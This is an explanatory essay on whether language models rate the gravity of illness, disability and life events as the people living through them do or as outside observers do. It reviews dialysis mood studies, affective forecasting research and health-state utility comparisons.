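# Whether language models judge the gravity of life events as the people who lived them do, or as outside observers do

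## Insiders, outsiders and a model that has only read about both

People who have never had a serious illness, a disability or a bereavement usually expect it to be worse than the people living with it report. Psychologists and health economists have studied that gap since the 1970s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about how bad such experiences are. Their answers are based only on text, some of it written by people who had the experience and some by people who imagined it. Experiments can test which group's judgements the models' answers resemble by comparing them with the answers both groups gave in the human studies.

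Haemodialysis patients, whose kidneys have failed, usually spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood outside the body. They also keep to a strict diet with little salt, little meat and very little to drink. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave 49 of these patients in Michigan, and 49 healthy people matched to them by age, race, sex and education, each a handheld computer to carry for a week. It beeped at random moments through the day, and each time the carrier rated their mood just before the beep on a five-point scale from very unpleasant (−2) to very pleasant (2). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

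At the end of the week, the healthy volunteers read a description of life on haemodialysis. The researchers asked them to imagine being that patient, in most cases for at least a year, and to estimate how much of their time they would spend in each of the five moods. Their estimates averaged −0.38, meaning they expected to feel bad on balance, whereas the actual patients felt good on balance. A slanted description doesn't seem to explain this gap, because patients who read the same text estimated a mood of 0.63 for the life it described, close to the 0.61 they gave for a typical week of their own.

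The study has weaknesses. Only 35% of the patients whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, although those who declined but filled in a short questionnaire put their usual mood at 0.74, no gloomier than the participants reported. Every patient had been on dialysis for at least three months, and on average for more than three years, so the 0.70 reflects the mood of people used to living with the illness and is little evidence of how they felt in the first weeks. "Slightly pleasant" may also mean something different to a person who has been ill for years. Riis and colleagues doubted this but could not rule it out.

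### Gravity, and who counts as an insider

Gravity here means how bad an event or condition is for the person it happens to. An insider is someone who has lived through the event or condition, or is living through it now, and an outsider is someone who judges it without that experience.

People are insiders or outsiders only in relation to a particular condition, so someone on dialysis is an insider about dialysis and an outsider about blindness. Experience of one illness may still affect how a person judges other illnesses, but the direction isn't obvious. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* reports that dialysis patients set higher values on hypothetical health states than students did. Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, found something closer to the reverse in British survey data, where people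 with serious anxiety or depression judged problems with pain more harshly than similar people without those conditions. So comparing "patients" with "the public" compares insiders with outsiders only if the patients have the condition that both groups are rating.

It also matters whether the question is about an event or the condition that follows it. A person who tries to imagine a blind person's happiness tends to picture becoming blind rather than being blind, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of how people mispredict feelings. Becoming blind may well be as bad as the outsider thinks, but it is a poor guide to what daily life is like ten years later.

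The −0.38 and the 0.70 are levels of mood. Another measure is how much worse life is with the illness than without it, and on this measure the Michigan patients were less cheerful. They estimated that their mood would have averaged 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, against 0.61 for a typical week as things were, a loss of 0.55. The healthy volunteers expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05. Insiders and outsiders therefore agreed that kidney failure takes away a good deal of happiness, but the outsiders' estimate of the loss was about twice as large. Both estimates are larger than the difference of 0.13 between the two groups' recorded moods. The patients apparently had not noticed how far they had adapted, that is, how far their feelings had returned towards their earlier level.

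### Three things a rating can measure

The beeping computer measured how people felt in the moment. The OECD (2025), whose *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* many national statistics offices follow, calls this affect, meaning a person's feelings or emotional states, usually at a particular point in time.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10. The OECD classes it as a life evaluation, meaning that the person has to reflect before answering. The rating can differ from how they feel day to day, so somebody can have a miserable afternoon and still rate their life highly. In the dialysis study, one beep in ten opened with a question about life as a whole, answered on a scale from −3 to 3. Patients averaged 1.1 and healthy people 1.3, again with no significant difference. The researchers did not ask the healthy group to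 predict a patient's life satisfaction, so there is no outsider forecast to compare with the patients' answers.

The remaining kind of rating measures what a person would give up to be rid of the condition, rather than how they feel. The size of the sacrifice is taken as the value they place on being well. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, call the value shown in such choices decision utility, and contrast it with experience utility, which is how good or bad life feels as people live it. They argue that the two differ widely in precisely the cases where people adapt.

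Health economists usually express the value placed on living in a given state of health as a health-state utility, a number on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Torrance, Thomas and Sackett (1972) proposed such a scale in *A Utility Maximization Model for Evaluation of Health Care Programs* so that planners could rank health programmes by how much good each did for its cost.

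One common way to get the number is the time trade-off. The respondent imagines living for ten more years in some state of health and then dying, and says how many of those years they would give up in order to spend the rest in full health. The calculation is

utility = (10 − years given up) / 10

so a person who would give up 2 of the 10 years has set a value of (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8 on the state. Eight healthy years are worth as much to them as ten in that condition. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* gives this same example. In that study patients and members of the public both worked from written descriptions of life with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities* describes the other version of the task, which asks people about their own present health and involves no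 imagining of an unfamiliar state. Its answers stopped at giving up all ten years, which means that nobody could rate their health as worse than being dead, even though other versions of the method allow for that.

A person whose health has a utility of 0.8 isn't necessarily happy 80% of the time, and for dialysis patients the two figures can be far apart. In *Measurement of quality of life in end-stage renal disease*, Churchill, Torrance and colleagues (1987) used the time trade-off with 60 patients who had haemodialysis in hospital. Their average utility was 0.43, equivalent to giving up more than half of one's remaining life for full health. Patients with a transplanted kidney averaged 0.84. These were different people from the Michigan group, studied nearly two decades earlier, so the results can't be compared person by person. But the same pattern appears in other conditions. Loewenstein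 and Ubel describe people with a colostomy, a surgical opening that empties the bowel into a bag, whose moods resembled those of people without one. If they had 120 months to live, they would typically have given up 18 of them to have a normal bowel again, which gives a utility of 0.85.

Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people whose mood is normal would still give up so much because they care about things their mood doesn't reflect, such as the range of activities open to them and the meaning they find in what they do. Churchill and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since patients' trade-off values correlated far more with their physical functioning than with their social or emotional functioning. Outsiders' trade-offs can also differ from their ratings of quality of life. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events in their own past and how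 their feelings about them had faded. Afterwards they rated the quality of life with paraplegia higher than before. In a follow-up experiment, the same exercise made no significant difference to the years of life people would trade, or the risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia and three other conditions.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers that encode nothing useful. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model goes through an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After many rounds, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text.

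Many kinds of people write about dialysis in the text that models are trained on. Patients complain on forums about the fluid limit, or describe a holiday planned around a clinic. Novelists have characters say they would rather die than live on a machine. Doctors write textbooks and charities write appeals. A model may also have been trained on psychologists' papers about how wrong healthy people are about dialysis. To predict all this well, a model has to infer who is writing, because a post by someone three years into treatment continues differently from one by someone who has just learned of a friend's diagnosis. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can continue in the insider's voice or the outsider's, rather than one with a single opinion of how bad dialysis is. The mixture depends partly on how much each group wrote. Far more people have an opinion about dialysis than have been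 on it, though each patient probably writes more about it.

Developers then train the model further so that it answers questions helpfully. They show it examples of good replies, and they have people, or another model following written guidelines, pick the better of two replies. The training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Most people comparing replies about dialysis will never have been on it. They might favour the reply that treats it as a catastrophe, because that sounds sympathetic, or the reply that reports what patients say, because that sounds informed. Without testing, it is hard to tell whether this training moves the model's judgments closer to those of patients or those of outside observers.

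The last influence is the prompt, the text that a user or an experimenter gives the model. "How bad is life on dialysis?" and "You have been on dialysis for three years. How was your day?" resemble the openings of different kinds of document, so the same model may answer them differently. People's judgments also depend on how a condition is described. Sackett and Torrance's 1978 paper *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* found that the value people set on a described state of health varied with the name given to the disorder and with how long it was to last. The training text, the later training and the prompt all affect a model's rating, and a single rating isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

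### Why the human gap makes a useful test

We can compare a model's judgments of how grave a life event is with those of people who have lived through it and those of people who haven't. On many other questions of value, no group has relevant experience that the others lack. Insiders and outsiders have both written about the same conditions, and where researchers have asked both groups the same question on the same scale, the answers show how far they disagree. For mood on dialysis, the two groups' ratings have opposite signs.

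The model isn't an insider, because it has no body that can fall ill. It isn't quite an outsider either, because an outsider is a person who judges illness from within their own healthy life. The healthy volunteers in Michigan misjudged even their own moods. They recalled the past week as 0.60, but the ratings they entered during that week averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues suspect that people who understate their own moods will understate other people's too. A model has no such week to misremember. If its answer matches the outsiders', that may be simply because outsiders' sentences are common in its training text, not because it did anything like the imagining that misled them.

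Insiders know more about how a condition feels, but whether a model should match them is disputed, because people disagree about whether insiders' values should count for more when a choice is at stake. According to Elliott and Tsuchiya, insiders' valuations might differ because they have better information about the condition or because they want different things. Better information is a reason to defer to insiders, but if they want different things, deferring to them means counting some people's preferences above others'. Health agencies in England, France, Canada and several other countries recommend using values from members of the public who judge health states described to them, on the ground that taxpayers should have a say in how their money is spent. Sweden's agency prefers values from people who have the condition. Elliott and Tsuchiya add that insiders typically, but not always,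 give the higher values, so an experimenter has to look up what both groups said about each condition before deciding which group a model matches.

A model's ratings also have to be compared with human ratings of the same kind. Suppose a model rated life on hospital haemodialysis at 0.43 on the utility scale. That would match the average rating Churchill and colleagues' patients gave their own lives, but anyone who compared it with the mood records from Michigan would mistake it for an outsider's pessimistic estimate.

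## How outsiders' forecasts of events go wrong

The healthy volunteers in Michigan imagined a long-standing illness. Psychologists have more often asked people to predict their own feelings after a single event, such as a break-up or a lost job. They use the term affective forecasting for predicting how an event will make oneself or someone else feel. Researchers can check an outsider's forecast against what insiders report.

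People rarely mistake whether an event will feel good or bad. They know that a divorce will hurt and a pay rise will please them, and the Happier Lives Institute finds no error worth discussing there. Their usual mistake is the impact bias, the tendency to predict stronger or longer-lasting feelings after an event than they later report. People can misjudge intensity and duration separately. Suppose someone expects that losing their job would lower their mood to 3 out of 10 for a year. If their mood only ever falls to 5, they have misjudged the intensity. If it falls to 3 but is back at 7 by the spring, they predicted the initial intensity correctly but misjudged the duration. A researcher who asks them only once, a year later, will find the forecast too gloomy in both cases and be unable to tell which error produced it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Accuracy and Artifact*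 that most forecasting studies ask about the strength of feeling at a single moment.

### Break-ups and tenure

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) surveyed 571 psychology students at the University of Texas. Everyone rated how happy they were "these days" from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship averaged 5.27, and they predicted that two months after one they would be at 3.89 on average. Students who had been through a break-up in the previous two months averaged 5.42, and those with an older break-up averaged 5.46. By these ratings, students who had been through a break-up were no less happy than those who had not.

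But the two groups were different people and may have had different events in mind. Some of the insiders had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the outsiders may have pictured being left. Gilbert and colleagues recognized this problem, so they then studied an event that hardly anyone wants, being denied tenure, a permanent post, as an assistant professor. They wrote to current assistant professors in one Texas college and to everyone it had considered for tenure in the previous ten years. In the covering letter, they said only that they were studying the lives of academics. They received replies from 33 people still waiting for a decision, 47 who had received tenure and 20 who had not.

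| Event and time since | Outsiders' forecast | Insiders' report |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, 2 months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, 6 months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure refused, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure granted, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure granted, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |

The assistant professors expected to be about 2.5 points happier over the first five years if they got tenure than if they were refused it. Among people who had received their decision within the past five years, the difference was about 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. But only seven of them had been refused tenure, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the researchers urge caution. The forecasters expected to be nearly as happy without tenure as with it by years 6 to 10, so if they were wrong, it was about how long recovery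 would take.

Both studies compared outsiders' forecasts of how an event would affect them with insiders' reports of how it had affected them. Neither asked participants to rate how bad a break-up or losing a job would be for another person, which is closer to what people ask a language model to do.

### What forecasters leave out

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons why people overestimate how long their feelings will last, and concentrate on one, which they call immune neglect. After a bad event, people reinterpret it in ways that make it hurt less. A woman whose fiancé has broken off the engagement may decide that he was never right for her, and a professor denied tenure may decide that the department wasn't much good anyway. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system. It works best when people don't notice it, because those who catch themselves making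 excuses stop believing them. People therefore learn little about it from their past troubles and leave it out when they forecast their reaction to the next one. They expect the pain to wear off by itself, so they predict that it will last longer than it does.

If that is right, the error should be confined to bad events, since people don't generally explain away good news. The students' forecasts fit this well. Those without a partner predicted their happiness six months into a relationship almost exactly, while forecasts about break-ups were about 1.5 points too low. The professors' forecasts fit less well, because they were also somewhat too hopeful about the first years after getting tenure. In later laboratory experiments, Gilbert and colleagues compared situations where people had room to explain away a disappointment with situations where they didn't. Forecasters predicted equally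 lasting distress in both, as one would expect if people don't know that they explain disappointments away.

Some evidence from patients supports this. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which people with a colostomy or a similar opening were less satisfied with their lives if they could expect to have the operation reversed than if it was permanent. Perhaps people who expect their old life back have less reason to accept their present one, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

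The other main explanation is focalism. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define it as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how far other events will influence our thoughts and feelings. A football fan who imagines the days after a big match thinks about the match, and not about the deadline at work, the car that needs fixing or the old friends who are coming to stay. When the days arrive, those things take up most of his attention, and the result can affect his mood only when he remembers it. The same applies to much graver events. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a mother who imagines her life seven years after the death of a child is unlikely to include her other child's school play. They add that it would be perverse of her to try.

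Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested the idea on college football fans in 2000. According to Levine and colleagues, the fans overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about it. Fans who first filled in a diary of what they would be doing in the days after the game made more moderate forecasts, but these were still too extreme. In *Affective Forecasting: Predicting Non-Formulaic Emotions*, Chou and Vacek describe a second experiment in which a diary of neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated forecasts as much as one that mixed pleasant and unpleasant activities. Apparently the activities don't have to be enjoyable, as long as they will occupy the mind.

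Insiders make this mistake too. The Happier Lives Institute recounts a study in which Californians and people in the American Midwest reported almost the same life satisfaction, about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to 5. Both groups, including the Californians themselves, predicted that Californians would score about 0.6 points higher, presumably with the weather in mind.

### A dispute about what the question means

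Immune neglect is a mistake about what happens to a feeling, and focalism is mainly a mistake about how often the feeling comes up. Levine and colleagues suspected that part of the impact bias arose instead because forecasters misunderstood the researchers' question. Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and then predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Because people have just been told to imagine the event, they may think the question is about how they will feel about it. After the event, researchers ask how happy people are in general without mentioning it, so people answer about their whole life.

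Levine and colleagues surveyed students before and after the American presidential election of 2008, and analysed the answers of 394 who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. Half predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and half how happy they would be about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to the predictions, which among McCain's supporters were 3.01 on a nine-point scale for happiness in general and 3.06 for happiness about the result. A few days after Obama's victory, the McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their happiness about the result were about as unhappy as they had predicted. When the researchers asked other students how they had understood the "in general" question, at least three quarters chose the reading that referred to the election.

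An experiment with exam grades measured how much of the forecasting error came from misreading the question. Students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after a disappointing grade. Those who were asked with the usual wording and then got such a grade had predicted 4.42 out of 9 but reported 6.36, an error of 1.94. The error was 0.63 among students who first answered a separate question about how they would feel about the grade, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. Clarifying the question therefore removed about two thirds of the error, and focalism or immune neglect may explain the rest.

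Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants, measuring errors in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In studies where researchers waited before asking how people felt, people had overestimated by 0.80 when the question was about happiness in general and by 0.37 when it was about the event itself. The second result was also consistent with no error, but few studies had asked that question after a delay, and 0.37 is not an especially small error.

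Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis had left out many studies that contradicted it, classified the rest with a faulty scheme, miscoded some, and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. The complaint looks reasonable for at least one entry. Levine and colleagues list the 1998 study of students' relationships at −0.10, a very slight underestimate. The forecasts about starting a relationship (5.79 against 5.91) produce that figure on their own, so they seem to have left out the much larger error about break-ups. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the overall pattern stayed the same after the exclusions and recodings their critics had recommended. Their own experiments also don't depend on how anyone codes the older studies.

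*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reports two larger field studies that measured the parts of the impact bias separately. Participants forecast how strongly they would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way and how the event would affect their mood. The first study followed 643 students through a midterm exam. Two days after the grades came out, the students' forecasts proved too high by 0.36 points for intensity, 1.16 for frequency and 0.55 for mood, all on nine-point scales. The old "in general" question, included for comparison, gave an error of 2.02.

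The second study followed 706 people through the 2016 presidential election, all of whom thought one candidate's victory would be good and the other's bad. On average, they forecast the intensity of their feelings about Donald Trump's victory almost perfectly, with an error of 0.04 points. They overestimated how often they would have those feelings by 1.37 points and the effect on their mood by 1.25. Frequency and mood were rated on eleven-point scales and intensity on a nine-point scale, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The error about mood also grew from 0.84 in the week of the election to 1.76 three weeks later, while the error about intensity didn't change significantly. People forecast intensity clearly better than mood in the election study, but only marginally better in the exam study.

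These studies followed the same people from forecast to experience, so differences between groups can't explain the errors, as they might have for the break-ups. But an exam grade or an election is very different from a bereavement, and nobody has shown that people would forecast their grief as accurately as their feelings about a president. If they did, an outsider who calls the death of a partner unbearable might be right about how a widow feels when she thinks of her husband, but wrong about how much of her week she spends thinking of him. The question "How bad would it be?" can refer to either, whether a person or a model is answering.

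### Forecasts by people who have already met the event

Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, studied graver events, using a German survey that interviews the same people every year. Respondents rated their current life satisfaction and predicted what it would be in five years. The economists took people who had recently been widowed, become unemployed or disabled, married, separated or divorced, and compared each person's prediction with the rating that person gave five years later. They found systematic errors and attributed them at least partly to adaptation that people had not foreseen. Such adaptation would leave new widows happier than they had predicted, and newlyweds less happy.

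The objection about wording is weaker here, because respondents rated their current life satisfaction and predicted it for five years later without being told to imagine an event. But within those five years a widow may remarry or an unemployed man may find work, in which case their later ratings reflect more than adaptation to the original loss.

These forecasters had experienced the event itself but were guessing about its later stages, as an outsider would. A woman widowed in the spring knows things about her husband's death that she could not have learned by imagining it, but she can only guess what the fifth year of widowhood will be like. Insiders in different studies have also lived with their events for different lengths of time. The students in Texas with a recent break-up were at most two months past it, whereas the dialysis patients in Michigan had been in treatment for more than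 three years on average. Anyone who compares a model's answer with the insiders' therefore has to say how long those insiders had lived with the event and which stage of it they were judging.

Insiders can also rate an illness differently in hindsight than they did while they were ill. The Happier Lives Institute describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, they rated it only 15 points higher. They also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time.

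### Events to which people adapt little

Gilbert and colleagues introduced their experiments by claiming that most events do little to change people's happiness for long. Surveys that follow the same people for years have since found important exceptions. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used fifteen years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then rose again, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they found work. People who had been unemployed before reacted as badly to a new spell of unemployment as people who hadn't.

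Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys to study disability in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*. The German data included 679 people who became disabled and had rated their life satisfaction for an average of about seven years before and seven years after. Their satisfaction dropped substantially at the onset and recovered little afterwards, and the British results were similar.

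This seems to conflict with the finding that dialysis patients' moods were close to those of healthy people. But Riis and colleagues had no record of their patients' moods before the illness, so they compared them with other people. Lucas measured life satisfaction rather than mood, and could compare each person with their own past. For unemployment and many disabilities, outsiders who predict a lasting loss of life satisfaction are therefore right that it lasts, but they may still exaggerate its size. A model's prediction of a lasting loss after either event could reflect outsiders' forecasts or insiders' own ratings.

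Outsiders can also be too optimistic. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study by Greene, Sturm and Evelo, who asked people how well others adapt to paraplegia and to depression. People tend to adapt better to paraplegia, which isn't always on their minds, than to depression, which by its nature often is, but the respondents predicted the opposite.

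## How patients and healthy people rate the same health states

Illness allows a closer comparison than break-ups or elections do, because patients and healthy people can rate the same state of health on the same scale. Patients usually rate it higher, but the difference varies widely with the condition and with how researchers ask, and for some conditions it disappears or reverses.

### Dialysis and colostomies

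In 1978 Sackett and Torrance gave short scenarios to a random sample of the public, describing the physical, social and emotional limits of various conditions and how long each would last. Riis and colleagues report that in that study healthy people estimated a dialysis patient's quality of life at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while patients rated their own at 0.56.

Churchill, Morgan and Torrance (1984) obtained almost the same figure from another group of patients. Those who had haemodialysis in hospital averaged 0.57, and those with a transplanted kidney averaged 0.80. When patients answered again six weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.80, so the ratings were fairly stable. But in 1987, Churchill, Torrance and colleagues found an average of only 0.43 among hospital patients on the time trade-off. Measured against 0.43, the public's 0.39 is only slightly too low. The patients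 were different people and the questions may have differed too, so these figures don't settle how wrong the public was, but they do show that published patient values for dialysis vary.

Riis and colleagues found that patients described their own moods accurately. At the start of the week patients put their typical mood at 0.78, the handheld computer recorded an average of 0.70, and afterwards they recalled the week as 0.70. The researchers had measured mood partly because they suspected that patients might exaggerate their happiness when summing up their lives, in which case outsiders' low estimates might be right. Patients may be used to sounding cheerful for their carers, fear that relatives and nurses will think them complainers, or remember the best moments of a week and forget the long, dull stretches. In the study, patients didn't differ significantly from healthy people on any of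 nine specific emotions, or in pain or tiredness. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference in mood of 0.23 points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Quality of life includes more than mood. *Quality of Life in Patients with End-Stage Renal Disease Undergoing Hemodialysis* compared 100 haemodialysis patients with 100 healthy people on a World Health Organization questionnaire, and the patients scored lower, especially on physical health. This doesn't conflict with the Michigan findings on mood, since a person can lack energy and still be in good spirits. It also doesn't show that outsiders judge patients' lives correctly, because nobody asked the healthy group to guess the patients' scores.

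Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, compared how five groups judged the same description of life with a colostomy. Two were groups of patients treated for rectal cancer, one with surgery that left them with a colostomy and the other with radiotherapy and no colostomy. The others were doctors who specialized in the disease and two groups of healthy people. One method they used was the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. Someone who would accept a risk of death of up to 10% gives the state a utility of 0.9.

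The patients with colostomies and the doctors generally gave significantly higher utilities than the patients without colostomies, who had been treated with radiotherapy. The radiotherapy patients knew rectal cancer at first hand, but they had never lived with a colostomy and may have been glad to have avoided one. The doctors were outsiders too, but they had presumably learned from years of seeing patients how people manage. This suggests that second-hand knowledge can bring an outsider's judgment close to an insider's, which is encouraging about language models, since all their knowledge is second-hand. But surgeons also have a professional reason to think well of the results of surgery, and Boyd and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two influences.

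### The disability paradox and a misreported study

Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one. Albrecht and Devlieger named this general pattern the disability paradox in 1999. Health economists have since adopted the term, including Brazier (2005) in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*.

Patients living with the same condition don't all rate it alike. *Surviving rectal cancer at the cost of a colostomy* surveyed almost 2,500 people in ten countries about how far their colostomy impaired their quality of life. About 74% answered "not at all" or "a little", and 26% answered "some" or "a lot". An outsider who expects a colostomy to spoil a person's life is wrong about most of these people but right about a sizeable minority. The patients' average hides this variation, so a model that matched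 it exactly would still be a poor guide to what a particular patient would say.

People often support the paradox with a much older study. In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and a control group of ordinary Americans. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a chapter on how life events affect well-being, the accident victims were less happy than the controls, though the difference was smaller than one might expect. The difference between the lottery winners and the controls was small enough to be explained by chance. The study is usually retold as finding that all three groups were about equally happy. The chapter traces this error to an influential 1984 review by Diener, which described "quadriplegics" as "no less happy" than other people.

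Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, interpret the study as the chapter does. The accident victims had largely adapted, but they were still less happy than the controls. Even this corrected interpretation rests on weak evidence, because the groups were small, Brickman and colleagues questioned them only once, and nobody has replicated the study.

A language model could repeat this mistake, because the one-line retelling may appear in its training text far more often than the original results. If a model answered that paralysis makes no difference to happiness, it would be repeating a popular claim from psychology and giving a higher rating than people who are paralysed give themselves. An experimenter who checked only whether the model's answer was higher than the outsiders' would wrongly count it as agreeing with the insiders.

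### Rating a description and rating one's own life

Researchers have twice pooled studies comparing patients' values with the public's, with apparently conflicting results. Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), in *Health state valuations of patients and the general public analytically compared*, found a difference that depended on what the patients were rating. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) summarizes their results from 30 studies: patients gave higher values than the public when valuing their own health, but the two groups gave the same values when both used the time trade-off to value written descriptions.

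The two analyses may therefore agree more than they seem to. If patients in the studies that Dolders and colleagues pooled were mostly judging written descriptions, we would expect no gap. Peeters and Stiggelbout's result also suggests that part of the gap may come from patients and the public valuing different things. A patient who values her own health is judging a life she knows in detail, while the public is judging a written description of no particular person. Her case may also be milder than the one described.

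The thyroid study had both groups value the same descriptions and still found a gap. In video interviews, 70 members of the public and 72 people with a history of thyroid cancer valued ten descriptions of life with a small, slow-growing thyroid cancer. Four described treatment or monitoring that had gone smoothly, and six described complications such as nerve damage or the cancer's progression. The public gave lower average values to all ten. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the difference was 0.044 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.08). This means that, out of ten years of life, members of the public would give up about five months more than survivors to be in full health.

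This gap is small, and the true one may be smaller. The researchers had calculated that they needed 94 people in each group, but they checked the results after 70 and stopped because the difference was already significant. Stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. The survivors were also older and better off than the public group, and the adjustment may not have fully corrected for these differences.

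The survivors also probably had not experienced everything they rated. Among those whose medical records the researchers had, 83% had had the whole thyroid removed. One of the ten descriptions was of active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer without removing it. A survivor who had surgery within weeks of diagnosis knows what it is like to be told she has thyroid cancer, but she has to imagine living for years with the cancer untreated.

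How researchers ask can affect ratings more than whom they ask. *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations* (2019) tested different versions of the time trade-off on people with type 2 diabetes in Nanjing, who all valued their own current health. In one version, 80 patients stated directly how many years in full health they would consider equal to ten years in their current state, and their average value was 0.87. In another, 80 patients chose repeatedly between a shorter life in full health and ten years in their current state, while the interviewer varied the length of the shorter life until they had no preference. Their average value was 0.70.

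The interviewers noticed that some patients disliked the first version's suggestion that they "give up" time. When the researchers reworded the question to compare two lives, 33 further patients averaged 0.74. The rewording changed patients' average value by 0.17, as much as the gap between patients and the public on dialysis in 1978 and almost four times the gap in the thyroid study. Using one version for patients and another for the public could therefore create or hide a gap of this size.

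### Adaptation

If the gap is real, the most obvious explanation is that patients adapt and outsiders don't allow for this. In *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, Stolk and van Nooten (2005) suggest that chronically ill people may reach high levels of well-being because they eventually adapt.

The dialysis patients' moods fit this account, but Riis and colleagues measured them for only one week, so they never saw anyone adapt. They found no relation between a patient's mood and years on dialysis. Perhaps most of the adaptation happens in the first three months of treatment, before any of these patients joined the study, or during the months or years of kidney disease that often come before dialysis. The same result would appear if dialysis had never had much effect on mood.

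Following patients from the beginning is a better test. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed new colostomy patients for six months, starting a week after the operation. They confirmed that patients with a permanent colostomy adapt more fully than those who might have it reversed, so adaptation evidently depends on more than the physical condition. Money may also matter. Lacey and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their team, which found that people with few financial resources adapted more slowly to disability.

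The national surveys that Lucas analysed in 2007 seem to show much less adaptation, since people who became disabled recovered little of their lost life satisfaction. But Replication Index points out that many of these people were older, and their disability may have been one stage in a general decline towards death. If their satisfaction stayed low because their health was still getting worse, the surveys provide little evidence about how a thirty-year-old would adapt to losing the use of her legs.

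The chapter also describes a study in which Bogart (2014) compared people born with a mobility disability with people who had acquired one later, and so had also experienced losing an ability. Those born with a disability were more satisfied with their lives. How long people had been disabled made less difference, and even those who had lived with an acquired disability for decades were less satisfied than those born with one, so the gap does not seem to be simply a matter of time to adjust. The chapter suggests that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, whereas others have to revise an idea they formed earlier and may never fully do so.

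The chapter's account of unemployment is more hopeful than the one Lucas, Clark and colleagues gave in 2004. People's satisfaction stays low while they are out of work, but later studies with better controls did not confirm that it stays low once they find a new job. A prediction of lasting unhappiness after re-employment may therefore be an outsider's exaggeration.

### Response shift

A patient's rating can also rise because the meaning of her answers has changed, which researchers call response shift. Lacey and colleagues use the definition from Sprangers and Schwartz, who distinguish three changes. Her standards may change, so that she now rates a life at 70 out of 100 that she would once have rated at 50. Her values may change, so that physical activity matters less to her and spiritual life matters more. Or she may come to understand "quality of life" differently.

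A woman who adapts by learning to care less about sport and more about her faith may be living better than before, in which case her higher rating is accurate. If she has only lowered her standard for a 70, which Lacey and colleagues call scale recalibration, she is no better off and the higher rating is a measurement error.

People do adjust their standards. In one experiment that Lacey and colleagues describe, older adults rated their own health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was simply "perfect health", they apparently compared themselves with people their own age. Dialysis patients might likewise be rating their health relative to other people on dialysis.

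Lacey and colleagues tested whether this accounts for the gap by asking 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions. The scale ran from 0, a life no better than death, to 100, an ideal quality of life. Many of the conditions were unrelated to health. Across all participants, the average rating was 83 for needing glasses to drive, 58 for infertility, 43 for unemployment with few prospects, 38 for a colostomy, 32 for paraplegia and 24 for the painless death of one's child in a car accident. Participants rated quadriplegia lowest, at about 16.

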